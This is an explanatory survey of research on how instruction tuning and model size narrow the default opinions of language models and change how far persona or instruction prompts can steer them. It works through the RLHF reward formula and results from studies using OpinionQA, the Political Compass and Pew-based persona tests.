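# How model size and instruction tuning affect the range of opinions a language model can be steered to express

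## Default opinions, steering and reachable range

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. If asked whether the rich pay enough tax, it will usually produce an answer, and its answers to many such questions lean in some direction. Researchers call these answers the model's opinions as shorthand. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) use the term in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, but state that they do not think a model has opinions of its own, only that its answers reflect those of the people who shaped it.

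A model often gives different answers when the prompt asks for a viewpoint. Its lean may shift or reverse when it is told to answer as a committed socialist or a retired army officer. Researchers disagree about what determines the size of that shift, including whether training a raw model to be an assistant makes it easier or harder to steer. Other results suggest that the shift depends on the model's size.

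The question matters in practice because one assistant serves people who want different things from it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with meat when it knows nothing about the user. This default is reasonable as long as the assistant switches to vegan recipes when it learns that the user is vegan.

### From base model to assistant

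A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. The result is a base (or "pretrained") model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may write an answer or five more questions of the same kind, since both patterns occur in the text it learned from.

Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the model into an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use in chat applications. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts paired with target responses, raising the probability of each target. Preference tuning uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a second model, the reward model, on those judgements so that it can score any response. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring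 responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective without a reward model, by training the language model directly on the pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

Suppose a developer wants a model that favours planning ahead, and trains it on a question about whether to fix a trip's itinerary or leave it open. Under SFT, the developer supplies the fixed itinerary as the right answer. Under RLHF, annotators mark it as the better of two answers, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and the language model learns to give answers that score well. Under DPO, the language model trains directly on the ranked pair. None of these training examples covers a user who asks for the spontaneous trip, so none of them directly teaches the model to follow that request.

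Model names usually include a size. The "8B" in Llama-3.1-8B stands for about eight billion parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Llama-3.1-70B has nearly nine times as many. Models with more parameters need more hardware. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) ran each of their 7–8B models on a single Nvidia H100 processor and split each 70B-class model across two. Models from different companies differ in many ways besides parameter count, including their data and post-training. Comparisons within one family, such as Llama 8B against Llama 70B, remove some of those differences, though not necessarily all.

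### Two separate quantities

Suppose two hypothetical models respond to the statement that the state should own the railways. Model A agrees 95% of the time by default, meaning when the prompt names no viewpoint. Telling it to oppose the statement lowers that to 5%, and telling it to support the statement raises it to 98%. Model B agrees 60% of the time by default, and the same two instructions move it only to 45% and 70%.

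Model A has a narrower default than model B but can be steered across a wider range. By default, A gives nearly the same answer every time, while B gives a mixture. On request, A's answers can be shifted across 93 percentage points, compared with 25 for B. Looking at defaults alone would therefore wrongly suggest that A is more rigid.

A model's *default opinions* are the distribution of answers it gives when the prompt names no viewpoint. Its *reachable range* is the set of positions it expresses on a stated questionnaire across a stated set of steering prompts. Dierking and colleagues make a similar distinction between default collapse, where a model's unsteered answers concentrate on one perspective, and steerability loss, where instructions to take another perspective stop working. They note that neither implies the other.

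Percentages like those of A and B can come from asking the same question many times. Santurkar and colleagues instead calculate them from the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of one). They take the probabilities of the answer letters, leave out the refusal option, and rescale the rest to add up to one. Bernardelle and colleagues take only the most probable answer to each statement, and get their distributions by having the model answer as thousands of different described people. A wide distribution in the first kind of study means that the model's probability is spread over several answers, while in the second kind it means that the model's answer varies with the person described.

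A model's default also limits how far a prompt can move it in each direction. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) define steering capacity as the distance between a model's baseline and the profile it would have if every answer went one way. Their steerability index divides the distance a prompt moves the model towards that extreme by the full distance between the two extremes. On a simplified version of the index that uses only each model's percentage of agreement, A scores 0.90 downwards and 0.03 upwards, while B scores 0.15 downwards and 0.10 upwards.

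So B scores higher than A in the upward direction, even though A ends up at 98% and B at 70%, because A had only five points left to climb. A low index can therefore mean that a model is hard to steer or that it started near that end of the scale, and readers need the baseline to tell which. Among real models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was almost entirely at one end of the openness scale before any steering. The index can also be negative, because a prompt sometimes moves a model in the opposite direction from the one intended.

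### Ways to steer by prompt

The most direct way to steer a model is to tell it which position to take. Dierking and colleagues gave models a "decision principle", such as putting individual autonomy first, and told them to follow it without exception, even when they would otherwise recommend something else. Few real users write such forceful instructions, so this test should be easier to pass than one that uses ordinary prompts.

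A persona prompt describes someone, and the model infers how that person would answer. Bernardelle and colleagues prompted models to respond from the perspective of 200,000 personas, including a Sri Lankan national-level athletics coach. That description doesn't mention politics, so any shift in the model's political answers comes from what it associates with such a person. In a second experiment, they added the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to the same descriptions, making each prompt both a persona and an instruction.

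Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of wording the same information for each group: an earlier survey question with the answer already filled in (party affiliation: Democrat), a short biographical reply in free text, and a plain request to pretend to be a Democrat.

Chat models also accept a system prompt, a block of text that comes before the user's message and sets standing rules for the conversation. It can hold any of the material above. Miehling and colleagues used it for a list of short first-person statements under the line "You abide by the following principles", and varied the length of the list. Longer lists generally moved the models further, though there were exceptions, most clearly in Phi-3-medium.

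Finally, a prompt can contain examples of how a person or group has answered before. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) put several of one respondent's survey answers into the prompt and measured how well the model predicted the next one. The prompt doesn't label the respondent's beliefs, so the model has to infer them from the answers, and that inference has to outweigh its prior, the leaning it brings to the question. Sorensen and colleagues call this ability *in-context steerability*. Dierking and colleagues use the same term for following an explicit instruction. Both involve overriding a prior with information in the prompt, but a model could be good at one and poor at the other, so it matters which one a study tested.

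Base models and instruction-tuned models need different steering methods. A base model treats "pretend you are a Democrat" as the opening of a document, which could continue in many ways. A series of questions and answers sets up a pattern whose most natural continuation is the next answer. Sorensen and colleagues note that before post-training became common, models needed examples in the prompt to work reliably, even on ordinary tasks such as translation. Instruction tuning removed much of that need because the tuned model has learned to follow requests.

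This makes it hard to compare base and tuned models fairly. An instruction handicaps the base model, and a bare list of examples may handicap the tuned one, which is tuned for conversation. To address the second problem, Sorensen and colleagues tested each tuned model on the plain format used for base models and on two chat-style formats, then reported the best result. There is no equally simple fix for the base model's difficulty with instructions.

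### The questionnaires

The Political Compass Test is a quiz of 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The answers determine a point on two axes, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). This makes results easy to plot and compare, but it limits each answer to four choices and reduces the overall result to two numbers.

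*OpinionQA* consists of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Santurkar and colleagues took from 15 Pew Research Center polls, all conducted in the United States. It includes the respondents' answers, broken down into 60 demographic groups, so a researcher can compare a model's imitation of people over 65, for example, with the answers that people over 65 gave.

The *World Values Survey* collects views on religion, family, politics and trust from people in many countries. Sorensen and colleagues use individual respondents' answers, putting up to 21 examples from one person in the prompt.

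*CDEval* contains 2,953 everyday dilemmas, including the trip itinerary, each with two possible actions. Its questions follow social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism versus collectivism and comfort with uncertainty versus a wish for structure. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students reviewed them. Dierking and colleagues chose the dataset because both actions are reasonable and each clearly belongs to one side of a dimension. They caution that picking an action in such a dilemma does not amount to a psychological profile or a national culture score.

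### Measuring the range

Four measures recur in this literature, and they answer different questions.

*Coverage* is the share of a questionnaire's score space that a model's persona-prompted answers occupy. Bernardelle and colleagues measure it by laying a grid over the political compass and counting the cells that hold at least one persona. *Spread*, which they call dispersion, is the average distance of those personas from their own centre. *Displacement* is the distance between a steered position and the model's default position, although the starting point can vary between studies. Bernardelle and colleagues measure the effect of a political label from the same personas' positions without the label, not from the model's answers with no persona.

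*Distributional alignment* brings in real people. It is the closeness of a model's distribution of answers to that of a human group. For each question Santurkar and colleagues compute the Wasserstein distance *W*, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving everyone from "a great deal" to the neighbouring answer costs one step, and moving them to the far end of a four-point scale costs three. With *N* answer options, the score for a question is

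1 − *W* / (*N* − 1),

and the overall figure is the average over all questions. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

Two hypothetical models show how much these measures can differ. Both have a default of 5.5 on a ten-position scale, and each is tested with 100 personas. Model C puts 50 personas at position 3 and 50 at position 8. Model D puts 46 at position 5, 46 at position 6, and one at each of the other eight positions.

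| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20% | 100% |
| Spread | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Largest displacement from the default | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Alignment with a divided public (half at 3, half at 8) | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Alignment with a centrist public (half at 5, half at 6) | 0.78 | 0.98 |

All five rows are correct, but they measure different things. D can reach every position on the scale but rarely uses most of them. Coverage gives a single outlying persona the same weight as a large group, whereas spread mostly reflects where the large group is. Alignment depends on which human population the models are compared with, and the two models' ranking reverses when that population changes.

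In published results also, whether a larger model has a wider range depends on the measure. Bernardelle and colleagues found that coverage of the political compass rose from 35.1% in Llama-3.1-8B to 49.1% in Llama-3.1-70B, while spread fell slightly, from 1.52 to 1.45.

The results also depend on the prompts. When Bernardelle and colleagues reworded their instruction without changing its meaning, the average position of Mistral-7B moved by 1.57 units, which is as far as its typical persona originally stood from the centre. Qwen2.5-72B moved by 0.35. Using a different collection of personas preserved the broad pattern but changed how densely the answers clustered. The answer format matters as well. Their procedure allowed a model to produce only one of four answers, so a model that would have declined to play a persona in ordinary use still received a position on the map. Dierking and colleagues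 found that some models that no longer picked the opposing option in a multiple-choice question could still argue for it in their own words.

A reachable range therefore always depends on the prompts and questionnaire used to measure it, and a position may be missing only because nobody found a prompt that produces it. Miehling and colleagues cite a 2023 theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that if language models perform Bayesian inference, then for any behaviour a model already shows, some prompt will amplify it. The theorem gives no method for finding that prompt.

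Coverage also depends on the number of personas used as prompts. Adding personas can fill new cells of the grid but can't empty any, so a figure based on 200,000 personas is not comparable with one based on 100. Bernardelle and colleagues tested the commercial model GPT-5.1 on just 100 personas and compared its results with those of the large open models for the same 100.

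## How preference tuning narrows the opinions a model gives by default

Researchers largely agree that an instruction-tuned model usually expresses a narrower range of opinions by default than its base model, though they disagree about whether post-training makes models easier or harder to steer. One reason for the narrowing is the objective that preference tuning optimizes.

### How a small preference becomes a large one

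For a given prompt, Dierking and colleagues write the quantity that RLHF maximizes as

average reward − (1/*β*) × KL(tuned model, base model).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. RLHF uses it as a penalty for drift, and a larger *β* makes the penalty weaker.

Take two responses, *a* and *b*, with rewards *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*). Write *P*₀ for the base model's probabilities and *P* for the tuned model's. At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from *b* to *a* brings no net gain, because the extra reward exactly equals the extra penalty:

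*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*) = (1/*β*) × [ln(*P*(*a*)/*P*₀(*a*)) − ln(*P*(*b*)/*P*₀(*b*))].

Rearranging gives the odds between the two responses after training:

*P*(*a*)/*P*(*b*) = *P*₀(*a*)/*P*₀(*b*) × exp(*β* × [*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)]).

Each response's new probability is its base probability times exp(*β* × reward), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. A reward gap between two responses therefore multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by exp(*β* × gap).

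Suppose a base model is equally likely to support or oppose state ownership of the railways, and the reward for supporting it is higher by 0.5. After training with *β* = 2, the odds of support are exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1, so the model supports state ownership 73% of the time. With *β* = 10, the odds are exp(5), or about 148 to 1, and it does so 99.3% of the time. Even if the base model had opposed state ownership 90% of the time, training with *β* = 10 would leave it supporting the policy 94% of the time.

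Papers differ in how they define *β*. Dierking and colleagues multiply the KL term by 1/*β*, while papers on DPO often multiply it by *β*. Under the DPO definition, a larger *β* means a stronger penalty and less narrowing, and the value 10 used here corresponds to 0.1.

The reward gap comes from annotators' choices. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference in reward between two responses equals the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers the first. If 55% of annotators prefer one view, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Putting this gap into the formula raises the annotators' odds to the power *β*. For a base model that starts at even odds, the results are as follows.

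| Annotators preferring the view | Tuned model, *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 | *β* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 62% | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |

At *β* = 1 the model reproduces the annotators' split, and above 1 it favors the majority view more strongly than the annotators did. The model can therefore give nearly the same answer every time even when the annotators were fairly evenly divided.

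The formula describes an optimum that real training only approaches. It also implies that two opinions that earn the same reward keep their relative probabilities, and much of what annotators judge, such as clarity or accuracy, is unrelated to opinions. SFT, which uses no reward, may also cause narrowing, because training on a single target response for each prompt pushes the probability of that response towards one.

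### Base and tuned models on OpinionQA

The 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues covered nine models with between 350 million and 178 billion parameters. Four counted as base models: ada and davinci from OpenAI, and j1-grande and j1-jumbo from AI21 Labs. The companies had tuned the other five on human feedback. The researchers had to rely on the vendors' public descriptions, and they warn that j1-grande may have had some instruction tuning, so the models do not form clean before-and-after pairs.

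"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared each model's default answers on OpinionQA with those of the American public and particular groups within it. The base models came closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, which suggests that the shift depends on how a company tunes its models. The groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models also resemble the annotators described in OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, and college-educated. OpenAI has not published who supplied the feedback for its commercial models, so a link between the annotators and the shift remains a conjecture.

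The distributional alignment scores for davinci and text-davinci-003, the newest tuned model in the study, add something that the ranking of groups hides.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

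The tuned model matched all of these groups, including liberals, worse than davinci did. It ended up relatively closer to liberals because its match with them fell by less.

Narrowing accounts for much of this. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while even people who share a party disagree with one another. To test this explanation, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution of answers so that the most common answer dominated. The model's answers closely resembled the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, was 99%, which is closer to an exaggerated version of Democrats' views than to the views of a real sample. The model's lean also varied by topic, and on religion it was closest to conservatives.

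Santurkar and colleagues then tried to correct the mismatch by using prompts to steer the models towards 22 demographic groups, including Republicans, Asian Americans and Jewish Americans, on 500 contentious questions. For each question they counted only the most successful of three prompt wordings, which favoured the models. Every model except ada moved somewhat closer to the groups, but scores mostly rose by similar amounts across groups, and groups that a model had matched poorly before steering still lagged behind. Text-davinci-002, one of the tuned models, had the smallest remaining gap. The test was demanding because a model had to match a group's whole distribution of answers, so a model that gave the group's majority answer on request could still fail.

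### Comparisons within model families

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of speakers. Its training text comes from many people, and a short prompt doesn't specify which of them is speaking, so each new continuation can read like the writing of a different kind of person. In their account, instruction tuning replaces this mixture with one consistent assistant voice.

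They tested this by having models write eight possible next comments for each of 1,024 Reddit conversations. The base models received only the thread, while the tuned models also received an instruction to continue as the user. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the eight comments share, and Self-BERTScore measures how similar they are in meaning, so lower scores on both mean more variety. The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct comments in the set, from 1 if all eight are equivalent to 8 if they are unrelated.

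| Model | Self-BLEU, base → tuned | Self-BERTScore, base → tuned | Vendi score, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 6.4 → 4.8 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.02 → 0.08 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 6.2 → 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.17 | 0.48 → 0.61 | 6.5 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.01 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.63 | 6.4 → 4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.64 | 6.5 → 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.01 → 0.31 | 0.48 → 0.65 | 6.3 → 3.3 |

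Variety fell in all six pairs on all three measures. The true fall may be larger, because Kang and colleagues removed exact duplicates before scoring. In both Qwen generations the larger tuned model was slightly less varied than the smaller one, so these results are no evidence that size makes a tuned model's default responses more varied. However, the difference in prompts may explain some of the gap between base and tuned models. Many of the threads are also about topics like video games, where variety has little to do with opinions.

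Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied the intermediate stages of post-training. They used the 7B version of Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage, and generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. Two lines of models, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The Think line learned to write out its reasoning from examples produced by two other models. The Instruct line started from Think's SFT checkpoint and trained on examples from a wider range of sources.

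In the Think line, SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning, and DPO removed only another 4 percentage points. In the Instruct line, 38% was gone after SFT, and DPO removed another 23 points. The two lines ended with similar amounts of the original variety, 38% in Think and 34% in Instruct. Preference tuning is therefore only one source of narrowing, and it had more effect where SFT had left more variety to remove. The broader data in the Instruct line had restored some of the variety that Think's SFT eliminated. Turning off Think's written reasoning did not bring the variety back, which suggests that the loss lies in the trained model and not in the format of its answers.

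Karouzos and colleagues also tested models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. These kept 93% of its variety on average. Most of the runs rewarded correct math, working code or following instructions, which probably creates no consistent gap between opinions. The result is therefore compatible with the formula, in which a gap of zero leaves the odds unchanged.

The most direct evidence on preference tuning by itself comes from *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024), which compared five pairs of 7B models. In four pairs, both models had instruction training and one also had preference tuning. The fifth pair included a base model, Llama 2, but it gave so many invalid answers that they left it out of the results.

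In their first task, they asked each model which colour it associates with each of 199 words. They simulated 150 people, mainly by changing the text before the question, and collected two answers per word from each. If one simulated person's two answers differ as much as the answers of two different people, the population consists of copies of one respondent answering at random. If the people really differ, answers vary more between individuals than within them. Humans scored 15.82 on this measure. No model came close, and preference tuning lowered the score by another 0.495 on average.

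The second task was to judge which of two things a third most resembles, for instance whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used the answers to estimate the probability that a population holds more than one concept of the same thing. Among humans, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Preference tuning lowered the models' probability by 0.079. Most models' answers also lacked the human pattern of greater disagreement about politicians than about animals.

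Both effects were statistically significant, though the pair built on Google's Gemma was an exception in several conditions. The effects were fairly small compared with the distance between models and people. Most of that distance existed before preference tuning, so removing that step would not be enough to give these models a human range of views.

### Variety of wording and variety of opinion

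None of the three recent studies counts opinions directly. Their measures can show a large change when a model's phrasing changes but its positions do not, and they can miss a change of position that involves only a few words. For example, "the death penalty deters crime" and "the death penalty does not deter crime" are opposite claims in nearly the same words. Two essays against the death penalty can reach the same conclusion with very different text if one is about cost and the other is about wrongful convictions.

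The results for wording conflict. Kang and colleagues found that tuned models repeated more of their wording from one comment to the next. Karouzos and colleagues found that vocabulary became richer on many tasks while meaning converged. In story writing, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The studies may disagree because they measured wording differently. Self-BLEU, which Kang and colleagues used, compares each comment only with the others, whereas the measure used by Karouzos and colleagues also penalizes repetition within a single text.

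Karouzos and colleagues test something closer to opinions with PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values. Think's answers varied 78% less in meaning than the base model's, but many still contradicted one another. Instruct's answers contradicted one another less. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether contradiction meant that a model sometimes takes one side and sometimes the other, or merely that its answers are incoherent. They also caution that a varied set of outputs may leave out whole viewpoints, and that a more uniform set may keep the ones that matter.

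A better method is to separate the opinions from the prose before measuring them. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) used a language model to reduce each response to short statements that someone could agree or disagree with, dropping facts, advice and pleasantries. Human annotators checked 398 of the extracted statements and accepted 98.2%. Yao applied the method to seven chat models' responses to 100 questions from real users, then measured how far apart the opinions were.

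Yao's study also showed that the number of opinions a model produces does not reliably indicate their range. The models produced an average of 338 opinions per question with no persona in the prompt and 204 with detailed personas, but the opinions produced with personas fell into 13% to 61% more categories when Yao compared samples of equal size. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less probable words more likely, did very little to widen the defaults, as did telling the model to consider diverse perspectives. Adding a single sentence that gave the model an occupation increased diversity 2.5 times as much as the more effective of those two methods. Yao did not test base models, so the study cannot show how much tuning had narrowed the defaults, but it does show that a very short prompt can widen a narrow default.

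### How much of the lost variety was worth keeping

Some narrowing is intended. A base model's answers can include nonsense or fragments of computer code, which count as variety until tuning removes them. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that most of the apparent loss of variety comes from removing such answers and from combining several views in one answer.

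Lake and colleagues drew five answers per question from Llama 2 7B and its chat version. On 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model. The chat answers were also about eleven times as long. For a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, they then used GPT-4 to judge what the base model's answers contained that the chat model's answer lacked. This missing material tended to come from unhelpful base answers.

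Lake and colleagues also sorted the answers to the controversial questions by stance. The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answer could change when the question was repeated. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and did so consistently. Its stance therefore varied less across repeated answers, but each answer contained more views. The researchers call this a move from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which a single answer presents several. They found no sign that tuning had suppressed particular viewpoints, though they tested only models of up to 7B parameters on two English datasets.

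The paper's figures suggest that quality can improve without all of the narrowing. The base model received a prompt with instructions and three sample answers, but no further training. Its helpfulness on the controversial questions rose from 2.21 to 4.00 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.78 for the chat model. That is about 70% of the chat model's improvement, while the overlap between answers rose by only about a third as much. On the open-ended questions, the prompt produced about two-thirds of the improvement, but with more than half of the narrowing.

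Data from Kang and colleagues allow a similar check of how much narrowing comes from selection alone. In one of their set-ups, the tuned Qwen3-14B chose among comments written by its base model but could not rewrite them. This selection lowered the Vendi score, a measure of variety, from 6.3 to 5.6. The tuned model's own comments scored 3.3, so selection reproduces only about a quarter of the fall. The base models' extra variety was not mostly noise either. On a measure of how closely a set of comments resembles real Reddit comments, where 1 is a perfect match, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 and the tuned models between 0.41 and 0.90. A closer match does not necessarily make a model more helpful, though.

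For tasks where answers can be marked right or wrong, Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity among correct answers only, to separate the loss caused by removing errors from the rest. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained. The same calculation can't be done for PRISM, because contested questions have no answer key.

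The quality-control argument is weakest for surveys. Every option in OpinionQA is a coherent answer that some Americans chose, so text-davinci-003 was not filtering out nonsense when it put 99% of its probability on one of them. It was not combining several views in one answer either. However, multiple-choice questions can make a model look more one-sided than it would in conversation, because it has to pick one answer even if it would have set out both sides in an essay.

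## The case that preference tuning makes models easier to steer

A narrow default range of opinions matters little if the model expresses others whenever a user asks. On this view, post-training reduces the variety of opinions a model expresses by default, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, including requests for unusual opinions. This training should therefore produce models like the hypothetical model A, which agreed with state ownership of the railways 95% of the time but took the opposite position on request.

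The argument depends on four claims:

1. The cost of a narrow default depends on how far the model moves when a prompt asks for another view.
2. Adopting a requested viewpoint is mainly a matter of following an instruction.
3. Preference tuning makes models better at following such instructions, even when annotators dislike the requested view.
4. A preference-tuned model can therefore express a wider set of positions on request than the base model it came from.

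The last claim has the least direct evidence. Most studies compare tuned models only with each other. The few that include base models either prompt them differently or find their answers too erratic to use.

### How one reward can narrow the default and widen the range

At the optimum of RLHF, a reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds between them by exp(*β* × gap). This formula applies separately to each prompt. If a user asks for an argument against state ownership, an essay in favour is a poor answer regardless of the annotator's own opinion. The reward can therefore be higher for one view when the prompt is neutral and higher for the opposite view when the user asks for it.

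Suppose that matching the requested view adds 0.5 to a response's reward, and that supporting state ownership adds 0.2 because annotators tend to favor it. The base model supports state ownership half the time by default, and when asked for a particular view, it gives that view 60% of the time. With *β* = 2, training changes its support for state ownership as follows.

| Prompt | Base model | Tuned model |
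|---|---|---|
| No viewpoint named | 50% | 60% |
| Asks for support | 60% | 86% |
| Asks for opposition | 40% | 27% |

Tuning makes the default more one-sided, but it also widens the gap between the two steered positions from 20 to 59 percentage points. Compliance rises by 26 points for the view annotators prefer and by 13 for the other. If the annotators' lean were worth 0.6, more than the 0.5 for compliance, the tuned model would oppose state ownership on request only 55% of the time, less often than the base model did.

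The argument holds only if annotators reward well-executed answers even when they dislike the views expressed, and if the training data include requests for such answers. When Dierking and colleagues trained models on one side only, models that had been highly steerable in both directions became progressively harder to steer towards the other side.

Training can make a model much easier to steer when the reward depends on the requested view. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) asked models to answer OpinionQA questions as members of a named group. The model wrote out its reasoning and then chose an answer. It received a reward of 1 if the answer matched the group's most common answer and 0 otherwise. This training raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 53.5% to 72.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on the answers alone raised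 it to 67.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% without this training.

Zhang and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of question, so some of that gain may come from the model learning what particular groups tend to think. Ordinary preference tuning also doesn't reward steerability so directly. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make a model easier to steer, but not whether ordinary preference tuning does.

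### Requested opinions in seven tuned models

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) found that the preference-tuned models they tested were easier to steer but gave less varied answers once steered. Their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, was the first to state this trade-off clearly.

They started with 60 stances from Pew surveys, 20 each on politics, race and gender, which form 30 opposing pairs. They chose questions that strongly divided liberals from conservatives, Black from white respondents, or women from men, and left out any stance that more than 75% or fewer than 25% of respondents held. Most of their personas combined a stance with one of these demographic groups. In a *congruous* persona, the stance fits the group, such as a liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. In an *incongruous* persona, members of the group are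 less likely to hold the stance, such as a liberal who wants a much larger military.

Each stance appeared in five personas. One had no demographic, and the other four combined the stance with each of two relevant groups, once with the stance first and once with the demographic first. For each persona, seven models each wrote 50 statements that such a person would agree with and others would not, producing 105,000 statements in total.

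GPT-4 read each statement and chose which of the two opposing stances it was more likely to support. A model's steerability score is the percentage of its statements that matched the requested stance. A model that ignored the request and always argued the same side would average 50% over a pair, so scores in the 80s are less impressive than they may look. Human annotators also labelled 1,200 statements, and GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 96.3% against theirs. (F1 combines the share of a judge's positive labels that are right with the share of true positives it finds.)

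Six of the models were based on Meta's Llama 2: two Tulu 2 models with supervised fine-tuning, two Tulu 2 models with DPO, and two Llama 2-Chat models, which Meta trained with RLHF. The seventh was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The scores below are averages across the 7B and 70B versions and the three topics.

| Tuning method | Stance only | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 81.1% | 82.0% | 71.3% |
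| DPO | 87.8% | 87.4% | 76.9% |
| RLHF | 90.3% | 89.6% | 79.6% |

When the persona had no demographic, RLHF cut the share of statements on the wrong side by about half compared with SFT, and DPO cut it by about a third. Liu and colleagues attribute these gains to better general instruction-following, which the argument predicts.

The study compares different kinds of post-training and doesn't include a model that was only pretrained. All six Llama-derived models had already learned to follow instructions. The "base" scores in its tables are for personas with no demographic, not for base models.

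Even the comparison between tuning methods has weaknesses. Meta and the Tulu developers used different training data, so the difference between Llama 2-Chat and the SFT models may have little to do with RLHF. The 6.7-point gap between the SFT and DPO Tulu models is better evidence. However, Liu and colleagues left the SFT models' statements out of the human check of GPT-4's labels because some were less relevant to the stance. The labels for the baseline are therefore unverified, and part of the gap may come from off-topic statements.

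### Which requests benefit

Liu and colleagues found the largest gains from RLHF on stances associated with political liberals and with women. Three pairs of political stances show how much this pattern varies.

| Requested stance | SFT | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal same-sex marriage is very good for society | 71.6% | 74.4% | 87.0% |
| Legal same-sex marriage is very bad for society | 76.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |
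| Offer undocumented immigrants a path to citizenship | 82.0% | 88.4% | 92.2% |
| Put border security and enforcement first | 84.0% | 88.4% | 79.8% |
| Greatly reduce the size of the military | 85.4% | 92.6% | 94.2% |
| Greatly increase the size of the military | 87.2% | 90.4% | 96.0% |

On marriage, Llama 2-Chat was 15 points better than the SFT models at arguing in favour and no better at arguing against. On immigration, it was worse than the SFT models at arguing for enforcement. This resembles the lopsided result in the railway calculation, where annotators' own leanings add to or subtract from the reward for compliance. On the military, though, Llama 2-Chat improved equally in both directions, and the DPO models improved on all six requests. The asymmetry may therefore come more from Meta's training data than from preference tuning in general.

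Despite this asymmetry, the two steered positions were further apart in Llama 2-Chat than in the SFT models for all three pairs. On immigration, 82% of the SFT models' statements favoured a path to citizenship when the prompt asked for that view, and 16% did when it asked for enforcement, a difference of 66 points. For Llama 2-Chat the difference was 72 points. A model can thus become worse at expressing one view on request while its total range on the question widens.

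Incongruous personas are a harder test because the model has to express a stance that is less likely for the persona's demographic. Across all seven models, scores were 9.7 percentage points lower for these personas than for congruous ones. The gap was 16.6 points in politics, 7.9 on race and 4.7 on gender. Liu and colleagues suspect that models overgeneralize from the demographic, writing a typical liberal statement for a persona described as liberal even when the prompt specifies the opposite stance. In politics, the gap was larger for stances on which the two political groups differed most.

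Preference tuning raised scores for incongruous personas but did not close their gap with congruous ones, which was about 10.7 points with SFT, 10.6 with DPO and 10.0 with RLHF. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the gap almost disappeared on race and gender, but in politics the score still fell from 100% for congruous personas to 83.5% for incongruous ones. Many real people hold incongruous views. According to Liu and colleagues' analysis of Pew data, 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

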